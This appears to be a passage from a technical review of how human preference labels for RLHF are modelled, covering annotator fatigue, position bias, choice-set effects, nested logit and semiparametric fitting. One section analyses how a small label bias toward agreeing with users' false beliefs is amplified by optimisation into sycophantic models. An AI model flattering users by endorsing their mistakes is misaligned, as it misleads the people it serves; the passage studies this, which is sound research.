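Other studies found little or no decline. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled techniques of social influence became faster, while agreement between them barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327. In *Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images*, volunteers who labelled more images of pressed plants were more accurate, though this may be because more careful volunteers kept going for longer. The largest study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), examined nine million annotations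 from Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that workers' quality was extremely stable over weeks or months.

Hata and colleagues also varied the quality required for work to be accepted. Workers above the threshold kept working at their usual quality, and workers below it tended to leave. This counts against the idea that annotators adjust their effort to whatever standard gets their work accepted, at least on that platform.

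None of these people were comparing chatbot responses. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, did track preference labelling, and reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour among annotators making binary choices. But that group had only five people, and Du does not define the quality measure, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast ε or β changes.

Survey experiments in health and economics come closer to measuring β directly. Participants make a series of choices between described options, and researchers fit a softmax-type model that lets the amount of noise change over the series. In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, the noise increased towards the end, which is equivalent to a falling β. But *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a study of beef buyers, cites a review of five such datasets that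 found no sign of fatigue.

Even when choices do change, the reason can be unclear. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses chose between shift patterns 12 times and grew more averse to losing whole weekends as they went on. They might have been tired and relying on one salient feature, in which case a learner should discount the later choices. Or they might have worked out what they cared about most, in which case it should discount the earlier ones.

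### Position effects and swapped pairs

In pairwise labelling, clicking the left-hand response over and over is the equivalent of giving a long run of identical labels. If the software places the responses at random, these clicks favour each response equally often and affect the fit in the same way as random clicks.

An annotator who reads both responses but strongly favours the first shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, whereas careless clicking does the opposite. Let γ again be the amount that coming first adds to a response's log-odds of being chosen. At γ = 2, an annotator picks the first of two equally good responses 88% of the time. With the order randomised, a true gap of 1 then becomes a fitted gap of 0.45, and a gap of 4 becomes 2.74.

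Showing the same pair in both orders can reveal a preference for the first or second position. If position has no effect and an annotator independently picks the better response with probability p each time, the annotator picks different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Averaging over pairs of varying difficulty keeps this rate at or below 50%. If the annotator instead ignores the content and independently picks the first response with probability q each time, the winner changes with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%.

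*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) derives this test and applies it to language models that act as judges. Across four model families, the winner changed in 55.4% of swapped pairs, more than independent noise can explain. The rate for Gemma was 78.8%, the same as for a judge that ignored content and picked the first response 88% of the time. The rates for Llama and Qwen were 47.3% and 42.1%, so the test could not show whether position affected them.

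That gap in the test is wide. If an annotator picks A with probability p₁ when it comes first and p₂ when it comes second, the winner changes with probability

½ − 2(p₁ − ½)(p₂ − ½)

Swapping the order of two responses changes an annotator's choice more than 50% of the time only if the annotator is more likely to choose one response in one order and the other response in the reverse order, which means that the position effect outweighs the difference in utility. An annotator with a weaker position effect might pick the first of two equal responses 60% of the time. When one response is better by 1 unit, swapping the order changes this annotator's choice 41% of the time, compared with 39% for an annotator with no position preference. Counting how often annotators choose the first response is a much more sensitive test for position effects. With the order randomised, the annotator with the 60%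 preference would choose the first response in 58% of these comparisons instead of 50%.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, ran this simpler check on people. They blurred the text and had 300 participants uncover it with the mouse, which showed what each person read before choosing the more helpful of two responses. Each of 1,000 pairs went to three people, with the responses placed on the left or right at random. They found no position bias (χ² = 0.29, p = 0.593). If the test included all of the roughly 2,900 usable judgments, the split was about 50.5% to 49.5%, and a bias of more than about 2.5 percentage points is unlikely.

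This is good evidence that position bias is not a large problem for every group of human annotators, and that results from language-model judges do not automatically carry over to humans. But each person judged only ten pairs, so they had little time to tire, and uncovering text with a mouse may have encouraged people to look at both responses. The test also measures only the average bias. If half the participants leaned left and half leaned right, the totals would balance, but small reward gaps would still shrink.

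People's labels can also depend on order in other ways. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that they gave texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so this effect would vary between annotators. The question order on a form is usually the same for everyone, so it shifts everyone's labels in the same direction.

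### Labels can be independent and still biased

Bias in the average label is easy to confuse with correlation between annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) separates the two with a hypothetical case of annotators who work under stress.

Suppose 20% of labels come from stressed annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose a comforting response. The comforting response's win rate then rises by 3 points. If the two responses are equally good, it wins 53% of the time and the fitted reward gap is 0.12. This happens even if each annotator's stress is independent of the others', because stress always moves the choice in the same direction.

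Correlated errors make the estimate less reliable. Suppose 1,000 annotators give one label each. They work in groups of 200, and labels within each group have a correlation of 0.1 because the annotators share a manager, a schedule and a run of distressing prompts. The 1,000 labels are then only as informative as about 48 independent ones. For two roughly equal responses, the standard error of the fitted gap is 0.29, but a learner that assumes independence would calculate 0.06.

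Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis to test. They point out that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators, and that most public evidence about psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers encounter violent and abusive material. But the arithmetic applies to any shared influence, including unclear instructions.

### The fit absorbs a shared bias

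In the earlier example of a preference for length, the fitted reward was β times utility plus a length term, and the fit was still perfect. Any feature of the response itself, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user, can bias the reward in the same way. Checks that use only choices with the same bias cannot detect it. The biased reward predicts new labels from the same annotators as well as any model could, and its log-odds sum to zero around any loop of comparisons because each response's bias cancels, just as its utility does.

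The biased reward has a higher likelihood than the true one. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a response that corrects it is better by 0.5 units than one that agrees. If agreement adds 0.8 to the log-odds of being chosen, annotators choose the agreeing response 57% of the time, and the fitted reward is 0.3 higher for agreeing than for correcting. After 100 labels on this pair, the expected log-likelihood is 7.9 higher under the fitted reward than under the true one, so the labels are about 2,800 times as probable under the wrong reward. More labels increase this advantage. A learner can correct the error only with other information about the bias.

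Bias distorts rankings more when true differences are small. Haak and Schaer simulated comparisons of 1,000 texts with true scores between 1 and 1,000, and shifted up to 200 of the texts by 200 points whenever an annotator judged them. The shift changed the ranking most when most true scores were clustered near the middle of the scale. Chatbot responses from one model are often similar in quality too, so even a modest preference for length or agreement could decide many comparisons between them.

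Checking whether annotators agree with one another does not reveal a shared bias. On some items in the study of medical data, the annotators felt certain and agreed on the wrong answer. A developer who dropped annotators for disagreeing with the majority would tend to remove the people who avoided such errors.

Shared errors can also come from the way people read. De Langis and colleagues observed that participants rarely skipped words near the start of a response but often skipped them near the end. On average, participants skipped 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. If most annotators stop before the last sentence, most will miss a false claim there, and adding more annotators won't help much.

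### Length, confidence and agreement in preference data

The responses used by de Langis and colleagues come from a widely used dataset of human judgments about helpfulness. Chosen responses averaged 142 words and rejected ones 130. That 9% difference is consistent with a preference for length, but it doesn't establish one, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity and confidence among the common sources of error in preference data. It gives the example of an annotator who prefers a fluent wrong answer, but doesn't estimate how often this happens. Confidence is harder to separate from quality than length is, because a confident tone is appropriate when the answer is right. Annotators who can't check the facts may treat tone as evidence, and the learned reward is then higher for answers that sound certain.

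The evidence for a preference for agreement is better than the evidence on length. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of human preference data by Mrinank Sharma and others, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The raw length figures lack such controls, though the 2024 result depends on how well the analysis measured the qualities it controlled for.

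Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the preference. An annotator may find an agreeing response more supportive or polite, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same false belief and think the response is correct. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Using different people for the two tasks would weaken that effect, but it would not help with a misconception that most people share.

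### How optimisation amplifies a small bias

A small bias in the labels can become a large one in a model's behaviour. As before, let κ be the weight on the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model agrees with a user's false belief with probability a, Shapira and colleagues show that training changes this probability by

a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / [a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀]

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/κ) over the agreeing responses, and m₀ is its average over the correcting ones. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

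In the example where agreeing responses have a reward advantage of 0.3, a model that originally agrees 20% of the time would agree 25% of the time after training with κ = 1. With κ = 0.1, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by exp(3), or about 20, and agreement rises to 83%, even though the annotators chose the agreeing response in only 57% of comparisons. Because of the factor a(1 − a), a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs is less vulnerable. If the original rate were 1%, training with κ = 0.1 would raise it to 17%.

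The direction of the change can depend on the strength of optimisation. The earlier result about average rewards applies to light optimisation. Under strong optimisation, a few responses with very high rewards matter more. Suppose all correcting responses have a reward of 0, while 95% of agreeing responses have −0.2 and the other 5%, which are unusually persuasive, have 1. Agreeing responses then have a lower average reward, −0.14. If the original model agrees half the time, light optimisation with κ = 1 reduces agreement to 48%, but strong optimisation with κ = 0.25 increases it to 76%. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

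Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure.

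On these prompts, agreement rose when the researchers kept the highest-scoring of several answers. A model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

These experiments support the step from reward to behaviour better than the step from labels to reward. A reward model might score an agreeing answer highly because its annotators liked agreement, or because it did not detect that the answer was false. The theory that connects biased labels to a biased reward assumes unlimited labels, a reward that can fit them, and a Bradley–Terry model that is correct or has only small errors. The last assumption failed in the four-response example, where the annotators favoured agreement but the fitted reward did not.

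## When the choice set is not fixed or not known

A label records what an annotator chose, but learning from it with the softmax rule also requires data on what they rejected, because the rule's denominator sums over every option they considered. If a user keeps the only answer they read, and the log also lists a better draft they never opened, the learner will count the choice as evidence against that draft. Even the correct list of options may not be enough, because the odds of choosing one response over another can depend on which other responses are available.

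### Red buses, blue buses and paraphrases

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's choice axiom with an example that economists now usually tell with buses. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. A traveller who doesn't care about colour should still take the car half the time and each kind of bus a quarter of the time. But under IIA the car and the red bus must remain equally likely, and the two kinds of bus are equally likely too, so each option gets a third. Painting the buses has raised their combined share from 50% to 67%.

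Pitis gives a version with language models. Of eleven candidate responses with equal value, ten are paraphrases of one another and one is distinct. The softmax rule gives each response a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together receive 91% and the distinct response 9%.

In reward inference, the error runs in the opposite direction. Suppose annotators first choose between the two answers with even odds, and then pick at random among the paraphrases of the answer they chose. They choose the distinct response 50% of the time and each of the ten paraphrases 5% of the time. A softmax fit turns these 10-to-1 odds into a reward advantage of ln 10, or about 2.30, for the distinct response, even though annotators like both answers equally.

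As with the ten identical cups of coffee, the error comes from giving each copy an independent shock, whereas an annotator's opinion of the shared content would affect all ten paraphrases together. Real choices often violate IIA. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study by Benson and others that found violations in many datasets.

### Decoys and the attraction effect

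Adding an option usually takes choices away from the one it resembles, but it can also make that option more popular, which is called the attraction effect. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto asked people to choose between products with different strengths, such as a cheaper beer and a better one. They then added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the products but not clearly worse than the other. Few people chose the decoy, but more people chose the product that was clearly better than it.

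Suppose annotators are evenly split between a brief response and a thorough one. The developer adds a third response that is as long as the thorough one but less complete, and the shares become 40% for the brief response, 55% for the thorough one and 5% for the decoy. A softmax fit now gives the thorough response an advantage of 0.32 over the brief one. As in the experiment with red and blue balls, no random utility model can explain this change, even with correlated shocks.

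Later evidence suggests that the effect is real but limited. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading numerical ratings. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is worse and not to have a strong preference already. Chatbot responses don't come with numerical ratings, so the effect may often be weak among annotators. It seems most likely when one response is obviously a worse version of another.

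### Choosing the best of several responses

Pairwise labelling avoids both effects in their basic form, because a pair has no third option. But some developers ask annotators to choose from longer lists. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) describes a training method for such choices that applies the softmax rule to the whole list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how applying the rule this way can reverse the learned preference.

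In their main example, 60% of people like one kind of message and 40% like another, and nobody cares which message of their preferred kind they get. If a list contains two messages of the majority kind and one of the minority kind, people choose them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. The fitted reward is therefore ln(4/3), or 0.29, higher for the minority kind. With one message of each kind, the fitted reward is 0.41 higher for the majority kind, which is the correct order.

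Xu and colleagues also prove when this reversal occurs. Let z be the probability that the original model produces a message of the majority kind, and let n be the number of messages in each list. For lists of three or more, the fit favours the minority kind if the majority's share of the population is below

(z − zⁿ) / [1 − zⁿ − (1 − z)ⁿ]

This threshold is the average proportion of majority-kind messages in lists that contain both kinds. If the two kinds had equal rewards, softmax would predict that people choose the majority kind in that proportion. When people choose it less often, the fit gives it a lower reward than the other kind. With z = 0.8 and four messages per list, the threshold is 66%, so a majority kind that people choose 60% of the time gets the lower reward. This happens because the original model produces the majority kind too often. With two messages per list, the threshold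 is 50% for any z, so the majority kind always gets the higher reward.

Xu and colleagues tested this with a real reward model and the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose an informative answer in about 70% of cases, whether it saw one of each kind or one concise answer and three informative ones. The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in around 70% of test cases, but the one trained on sets of four did so in less than half.

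The softmax rule predicts this result. In the sets of four, the concise answer is chosen 30% of the time and each informative answer about 23%, so the fitted reward is 0.25 higher for the concise answer. The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a neural network, but not how often it occurs with people, because the annotators were simulated. The published results come from one prompt, although Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results.

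They suggest that converting each choice into several pairwise comparisons might be more robust, but warn that it could have other flaws. The obvious conversion, in which the chosen answer beats each of the others, doesn't help here. Out of 100 choices, the 30 for the concise answer produce 90 wins over informative ones, while the 70 for informative answers produce 70 wins over the concise one. The concise answer wins 56% of these comparisons, and its fitted advantage is again 0.25.

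Asking for a full ranking would work better. Annotators who want information would place all three informative answers above the concise one, so informative answers would win 70% of the mixed pairs. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often split rankings into pairs.

### How other responses can still affect pairwise labels

Xu and colleagues' standard reward model ranked responses correctly when it learned from pairs. Pitis therefore describes their work too broadly in citing it as showing that a reward model trained under the Bradley–Terry assumption misranks responses when one category has many near-duplicates. Near-duplicates can still distort a fit to pairwise labels, but for a different reason.

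Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and half prefer A to C. No set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits these rates exactly. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses by the sum of their win rates, which is 1.10 for A and 1.05 for B. If we add a near-copy of C with the same win rates against A and B, the sums become 1.60 for A and 1.70 for B. B now ranks first, although 60% of annotators still prefer A to B. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, adding the copy would not change the rewards.

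*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a similar reversal in a simulation. When the data covered only two responses, the trained policy almost always gave the one that the majority preferred. When the data also covered a third response, the policy switched almost entirely to the other of the original two.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates. In their case study, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who gave different weights to food, art and romance. The standard reward model scored romance highest. After the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions, it scored art highest.

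The proposed remedy gives less weight to a response when others are close to it. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. In the example with A, B and C, if the near-copies of C split C's original weight between them, A ranks first again.

This method requires a measure of similarity between responses, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the result depends on which measure the developer chooses. Procaccia and colleagues say that their case study doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice.

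Annotators who see only two responses may also have others in mind. If they compare both with the same imagined ideal answer, this causes no special difficulty, because closeness to the ideal can serve as utility. But if they compare them with a response they read recently, that response could act as a decoy. The choice would then be among three responses, and the learner would not know the third. It is unclear how often this happens with chatbot responses.

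Pairwise labels can also cause problems when a developer uses them to set the probabilities of many responses. Xu and colleagues examine inclusive learning, which trains a language model so that the odds between two responses match the odds that people choose one over the other. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can express in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can express in 100 ways. Inclusive learning then trains the model to make each version of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each version of the second. Because the second idea has ten times as many versions, the first appears only 13% of the time (15 out of 115). Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour longer answers because they usually have more possible wordings.

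Standard RLHF avoids this problem because equal rewards leave the original model's probabilities unchanged. If that model gives the ten paraphrases together half the probability and the distinct response the other half, those shares stay the same. Pitis's figure of 91% arises only if the original model gives all eleven responses equal probability.

### When the learner is wrong about the options

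So far the learner has usually known which responses were available. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when it doesn't know. In their opening example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

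Freedman and colleagues classified these errors by how the learner's assumed choice set differs from the true one, and by whether the best option in either set was available to the person. They simulated people demonstrating routes through four small gridworlds. In the table below, regret is how much less reward the robot gets than one that knows the true choice set, so a negative number means the error helped.

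| Best option available to the person? | Learner's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The errors in the first three rows were harmless on average because the person chose the same route from either set. In that case, swapping the real and assumed sets reverses the sign of the regret, so gains and losses cancel if both arrangements are equally likely, although an individual error could still be harmful.

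The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the robot assumes they had. Suppose someone sees two poor routes and picks the slightly better one. If the robot's assumed set contains that route and several good ones, but not the rejected route, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wanted. The largest regret was 24.7, although the median was zero for every type of error.

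Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes the severe error less likely. But this protects the learner only if the person considered at least two options. An annotator who reads only one of two responses and selects it has considered one option, which can also happen under rational inattention. If the unread response was better, the annotator has chosen the worst option in the learner's assumed set, even though that set includes both responses.

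These results come from 24 randomly generated pairs of choice sets for each type of error, so the averages are rough. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the regret was 0.67. None of the experiments used comparisons between responses, where the developer at least knows what appeared on the screen.

### Ties and "neither"

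Annotation software can also change the choice set by leaving out answers that annotators want to give. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer A, 10% prefer B and 60% see no difference. If the software forces a choice and the indifferent annotators pick at random, A wins 60% of the time and the fitted gap between A and B is 0.41. If 70% of the indifferent annotators instead pick B because it is longer, A wins only 48% of the time and the fit ranks B higher, although three times as many people prefer A.

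Allowing ties reveals how many annotators are undecided, but the developer still has to decide what a tie means:

- Halpern and colleagues mention counting a tie as half a win for each response. This gives a gap of 0.41, the same as random picking.
- Dropping the ties leaves A with 75% of the remaining labels and a gap of 1.10. This is correct if the odds of choosing A over B among people with a preference follow the Bradley–Terry model.
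- The developer can assume that annotators report a tie whenever the difference they perceive, including logistic noise, is below some threshold. The shares then imply a gap of 0.67.

All three methods rank A first, but the largest gap is more than twice the smallest. The shares for one pair can't show which method is right. Forced choices from a separate group would help, because A would win 66% of them under the threshold model and 60% under random picking.

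A "neither" option can help distinguish two excellent responses from two harmful ones. A forced choice can't, because it depends only on the gap between their utilities. Suppose "neither" has a utility of 0 and β = 1. If both responses are worth 2, a softmax annotator chooses "neither" 6% of the time. If both are worth −2, the annotator chooses it 79% of the time. Without that option, annotators split evenly between the two responses in both cases.

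### What nested logit would require

Pitis recommends the nested logit model for choices among similar responses. The developer groups them into nests, and annotators follow the softmax rule within each nest k with its own inverse temperature βₖ. The probability of choosing the nest itself is proportional to exp(μ·Iₖ), where

Iₖ = (1/βₖ) · ln Σ exp(βₖ·uᵢ)

The sum covers the responses in the nest, and μ sets how strongly the choice between nests depends on their values. If μ equals βₖ for every nest, the model reduces to plain softmax. If μ is smaller, responses in the same nest mostly compete with one another.

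With the ten paraphrases and one distinct response, the odds of choosing a paraphrase are 10 raised to the power μ/βₖ. The paraphrases together receive 91% of choices when μ/βₖ is 1, 76% when it is 0.5 and 56% when it is 0.1.

The same correction applies to the Oppenheimer experiment. When annotators choose an informative answer 70% of the time from a set with three of them, the fitted advantage of an informative answer, multiplied by μ, is

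ln(0.7/0.3) − (μ/βₖ) · ln 3

This is −0.25 under plain softmax, 0.30 when the ratio is 0.5, and close to the pairwise value of 0.85 when the ratio is near zero. A ratio above 0.77 still gives the wrong order, so the developer has to estimate how similar annotators find the answers as well as group them correctly.

Pairwise data may not contain that information. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study a more flexible model with correlated normal shocks, and prove that infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations produce the same pairwise probabilities. For example, if all responses have the same average utility, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. They also prove that best-of-three choices identify the model, up to shifts and rescaling that don't affect choices.

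Nested logit is more restrictive, so pairwise comparisons can sometimes be enough if the developer already knows the nests. The log-odds for a pair are βₖ times the utility gap if both options are in the same nest, and μ times the gap if they are in different nests. Suppose A and B are in one nest and C is in another. If the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 0.5 for A over C and 0 for B over C, then βₖ is twice μ. This method fails if A and B have equal utility. Combining annotators with different tastes can also stop log-odds from adding up across pairs.

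In the Arena data, log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the fitted scores predicted, which nesting could explain. If βₖ were 1.37 times μ for the ten paraphrases, their combined share would fall only from 91% to 84%. Paraphrases are probably more alike than two versions of a model, so the right correction could be much larger.

Pitis knows of no work that has developed RLHF with nested logit. The developer would have to decide how to group the responses, but a response may resemble one group in content and another in style. When μ is no larger than βₖ, nested logit is a random utility model, so it can't reproduce the attraction effect.

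## Changing the model or changing the labelling task

Nested logit fixes only the softmax rule's treatment of similar responses. Other remedies are to estimate β, drop the logistic curve, model people's habits, or train annotators to choose as the model assumes. Each needs information that preference labels usually lack, and none makes it possible to determine from choices alone whether a shared preference is a bias.

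### Estimating β

The smallest change is to keep the softmax rule but give each person or type of feedback its own β. Suppose two annotators label some of the same pairs, and the first annotator's log-odds are always four times the second's. The learner can put both on the same scale by giving the first annotator a β four times as high. But choices identify only β times utility, so the first annotator may instead have preferences that are four times as strong.

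Ghosal and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by calibrating β on a known reward function. Their analysis also explains why setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. If a person picks an option that is worse by 1 unit, that choice has a probability of 27% under the true reward function at β = 1, but 0.7% at β = 5. A learner that assumes β = 5 therefore treats an ordinary mistake as strong evidence against the true reward function. If the person always picks the better option, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones at any β.

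Estimating β can help even when people are biased. In simulations, the learner did better with a fitted β than with the default of 1 when demonstrators were short-sighted or cared mostly about the most intense moment, but not when they were over-optimistic. When the short-sightedness was severe, softmax could reproduce the behaviour closely, but all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well, so the learner couldn't identify the true one.

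The evidence from real people comes from only seven participants, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations, which participants gave using deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, because participants answered almost all of them correctly. β may matter more for annotators, who find many comparisons harder, but their task has no announced reward function to calibrate β against.

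A better β can't remove a preference for length, because it only rescales the reward.

### Letting the data set the curve

A learner can also stop assuming that the link function is logistic and estimate it from the labels. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, adapts a method that economists developed for choices with an unknown link. As in direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model itself represents the reward:

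1. Annotators choose A over B with probability F(r(A) − r(B)), where F is an unknown increasing curve.
2. The DPO formula gives r(y) as κ ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant, where π is the best policy for r, π₀ is the original model and κ is the penalty weight.
3. The constant cancels within a pair, so the reward gap is κt, where t = ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − ln[π(B)/π₀(B)].
4. The choice probability is therefore F(κt). Since F is unknown anyway, the learner can absorb κ into it and write the probability as G(t). Economists call this a single-index model because everything about the pair affects the choice through one number, t.
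5. For any candidate policy, the learner computes t for every labelled pair and finds the increasing curve G that makes the labels most probable. It then adjusts the policy to make them more probable still, and repeats.
6. Doubling every t and stretching G to match gives the same fit, so the labels don't fix the scale. The developer sets it by deciding how far the policy may move from the original model.

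Kallus also gives two variants of step 5. One replaces the increasing curve with a smooth average of the labels at similar values of t. The other looks for a policy that gives a higher t to pairs the first response won than to pairs it lost, without estimating a curve.

The method can recover the spacing between rewards without knowing the curve because reward gaps add along a chain. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 82% of the time. The first two gaps must be equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large, and a gap of that size must produce an 82% win rate. If D beats E 82% of the time on another prompt, the learner can infer that their gap is also twice the gap between A and B. Converting 75% and 82% to gaps with the logistic curve would make it only 1.4 times as large.

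When annotators click at random on a fixed share of comparisons, their probability of choosing the higher-reward option still rises with the reward gap, so the learner can estimate the flattened choice curve and correct its underestimates of large gaps.

Several assumptions remain. All pairs, prompts and annotators must share one curve, which fails if annotators notice a broken table more reliably than an equally serious wrong drug dose. Kallus notes that if the noise can vary freely between pairs, one can generally learn little more from the labels than which response in each pair is better, which is also what the sign estimator relies on. The comparisons must be varied enough to link different gaps. The theory also requires that the language model can represent the best policy exactly, and ordinary DPO has trouble when it can't. Finally, r is still whatever drives the choices, so it includes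 any shared preference for length.

Kallus tested the methods on simulated labels, using a link that averaged two shifted logistic curves. A larger shift moved the link further from the ordinary logistic. At the largest shift, a reward gap of 1 gave a win rate of only 56%, while a gap of 2 gave 94%. In a small synthetic problem with 1,000 labelled pairs, all the methods did well when the true link was logistic. DPO did worse as the shift grew, while the version with the smooth average did best throughout.

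An experiment with the language model Qwen3-0.6B and 5,000 prompts showed the same general pattern, though over only four runs. The most stable of the new methods was a ranking version that still used a logistic loss. A reward model and an artificial link generated the labels, so the experiment shows what happens when the curve is wrong by a known amount, but not how far human annotators depart from the logistic.

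The algorithm in *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, generates outputs from the old and new policies, and asks evaluators which they prefer. If the majority prefers the new policy, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise, it moves them the opposite way. It estimates neither the curve nor the rewards, and requires only that the curve be smooth, increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero.

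However, a majority vote doesn't always favour the policy with the higher average reward. Suppose a change improves 60% of answers by 1 unit and makes the other 40% worse by 5 units. The average falls by 1.4 units, but evaluators who reliably compare single answers will prefer the change 60% of the time. Zhang and Ying address this by having evaluators compare batches of outputs by their average quality. They acknowledge that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately. The method also needs new labels at every step, and one part of its error bound halves only when the number of comparisons rises sixteenfold.

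For leaderboards, a developer may not need utilities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's score directly from choice probabilities, for example as its average win rate against the other models. This score has a clear meaning even when preferences form a cycle, and the paper shows how to calculate valid confidence intervals for it using flexible machine-learning estimates. But an average win rate depends on the opponents. In the earlier example with A, B and C, adding a near-copy of C moved B above A.

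### Modelling habits

None of these methods describes an annotator who keeps making the same mistake. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) applies the softmax rule to whole policies (complete ways of behaving) instead of separate actions. The probability that a person follows a policy is proportional to exp(β × the policy's expected reward). The learner then uses the person's actions to update the probability that they are following each policy.

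In their example, a commuter takes a slower route to work four days in a row. Given the commuter's reward function, ordinary softmax still predicts the fastest route on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent. The policy version predicts the slower route again.

A simplified version for annotators has only two policies, which are to read both responses and pick the better one, or to always pick the first. Suppose reading is worth 1 unit more to the annotator and β = 1, so the learner initially assigns a 73% probability to the annotator reading. The order is random, so an annotator who reads picks the first response half the time. If the annotator picks the first response five times in a row, the probability that they are following the second policy rises from 27% to 92%. The learner can then give their labels little weight.

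Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In three kitchen layouts, ordinary softmax predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did almost as well as a model trained on a large set of human games, although it adapted to each player from less than three minutes of play.

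In those tests the learner knew the reward, because the aim of the game was clear. Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work, but argue that if softmax can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour. Their argument is too strong, since a fit with the wrong curve can still rank responses correctly. A better model of habits could plausibly improve reward inference, but habits also create a new ambiguity. An annotator who keeps choosing long responses may like them or may choose them out of habit.

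### Separating values from biases

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't resolve this ambiguity. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. Many combinations produce exactly the same behaviour:

- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, always trying to do as badly as possible, and has the opposite values.
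- The person values nothing, and their planner is just a list of habits.

The softmax rule gives an example of the second case. Reversing the sign of every utility and of β leaves β × utility unchanged, so every choice probability stays the same. This holds in every situation, so even data from new situations can't distinguish the two combinations of utilities and β.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either, because these three explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. A realistic account of a person, with separate values and many specific biases, is likely to be more complicated. The learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake. For instance, assuming that β is positive rules out the anti-rational annotator.

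Rohin Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn simulated people's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance. Their methods still needed assumptions, either that the learner already knew the reward for some tasks or, as a starting point, that people were close to optimal. Learning the biases could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the approximate planner that made this learning possible introduced larger errors of its own.

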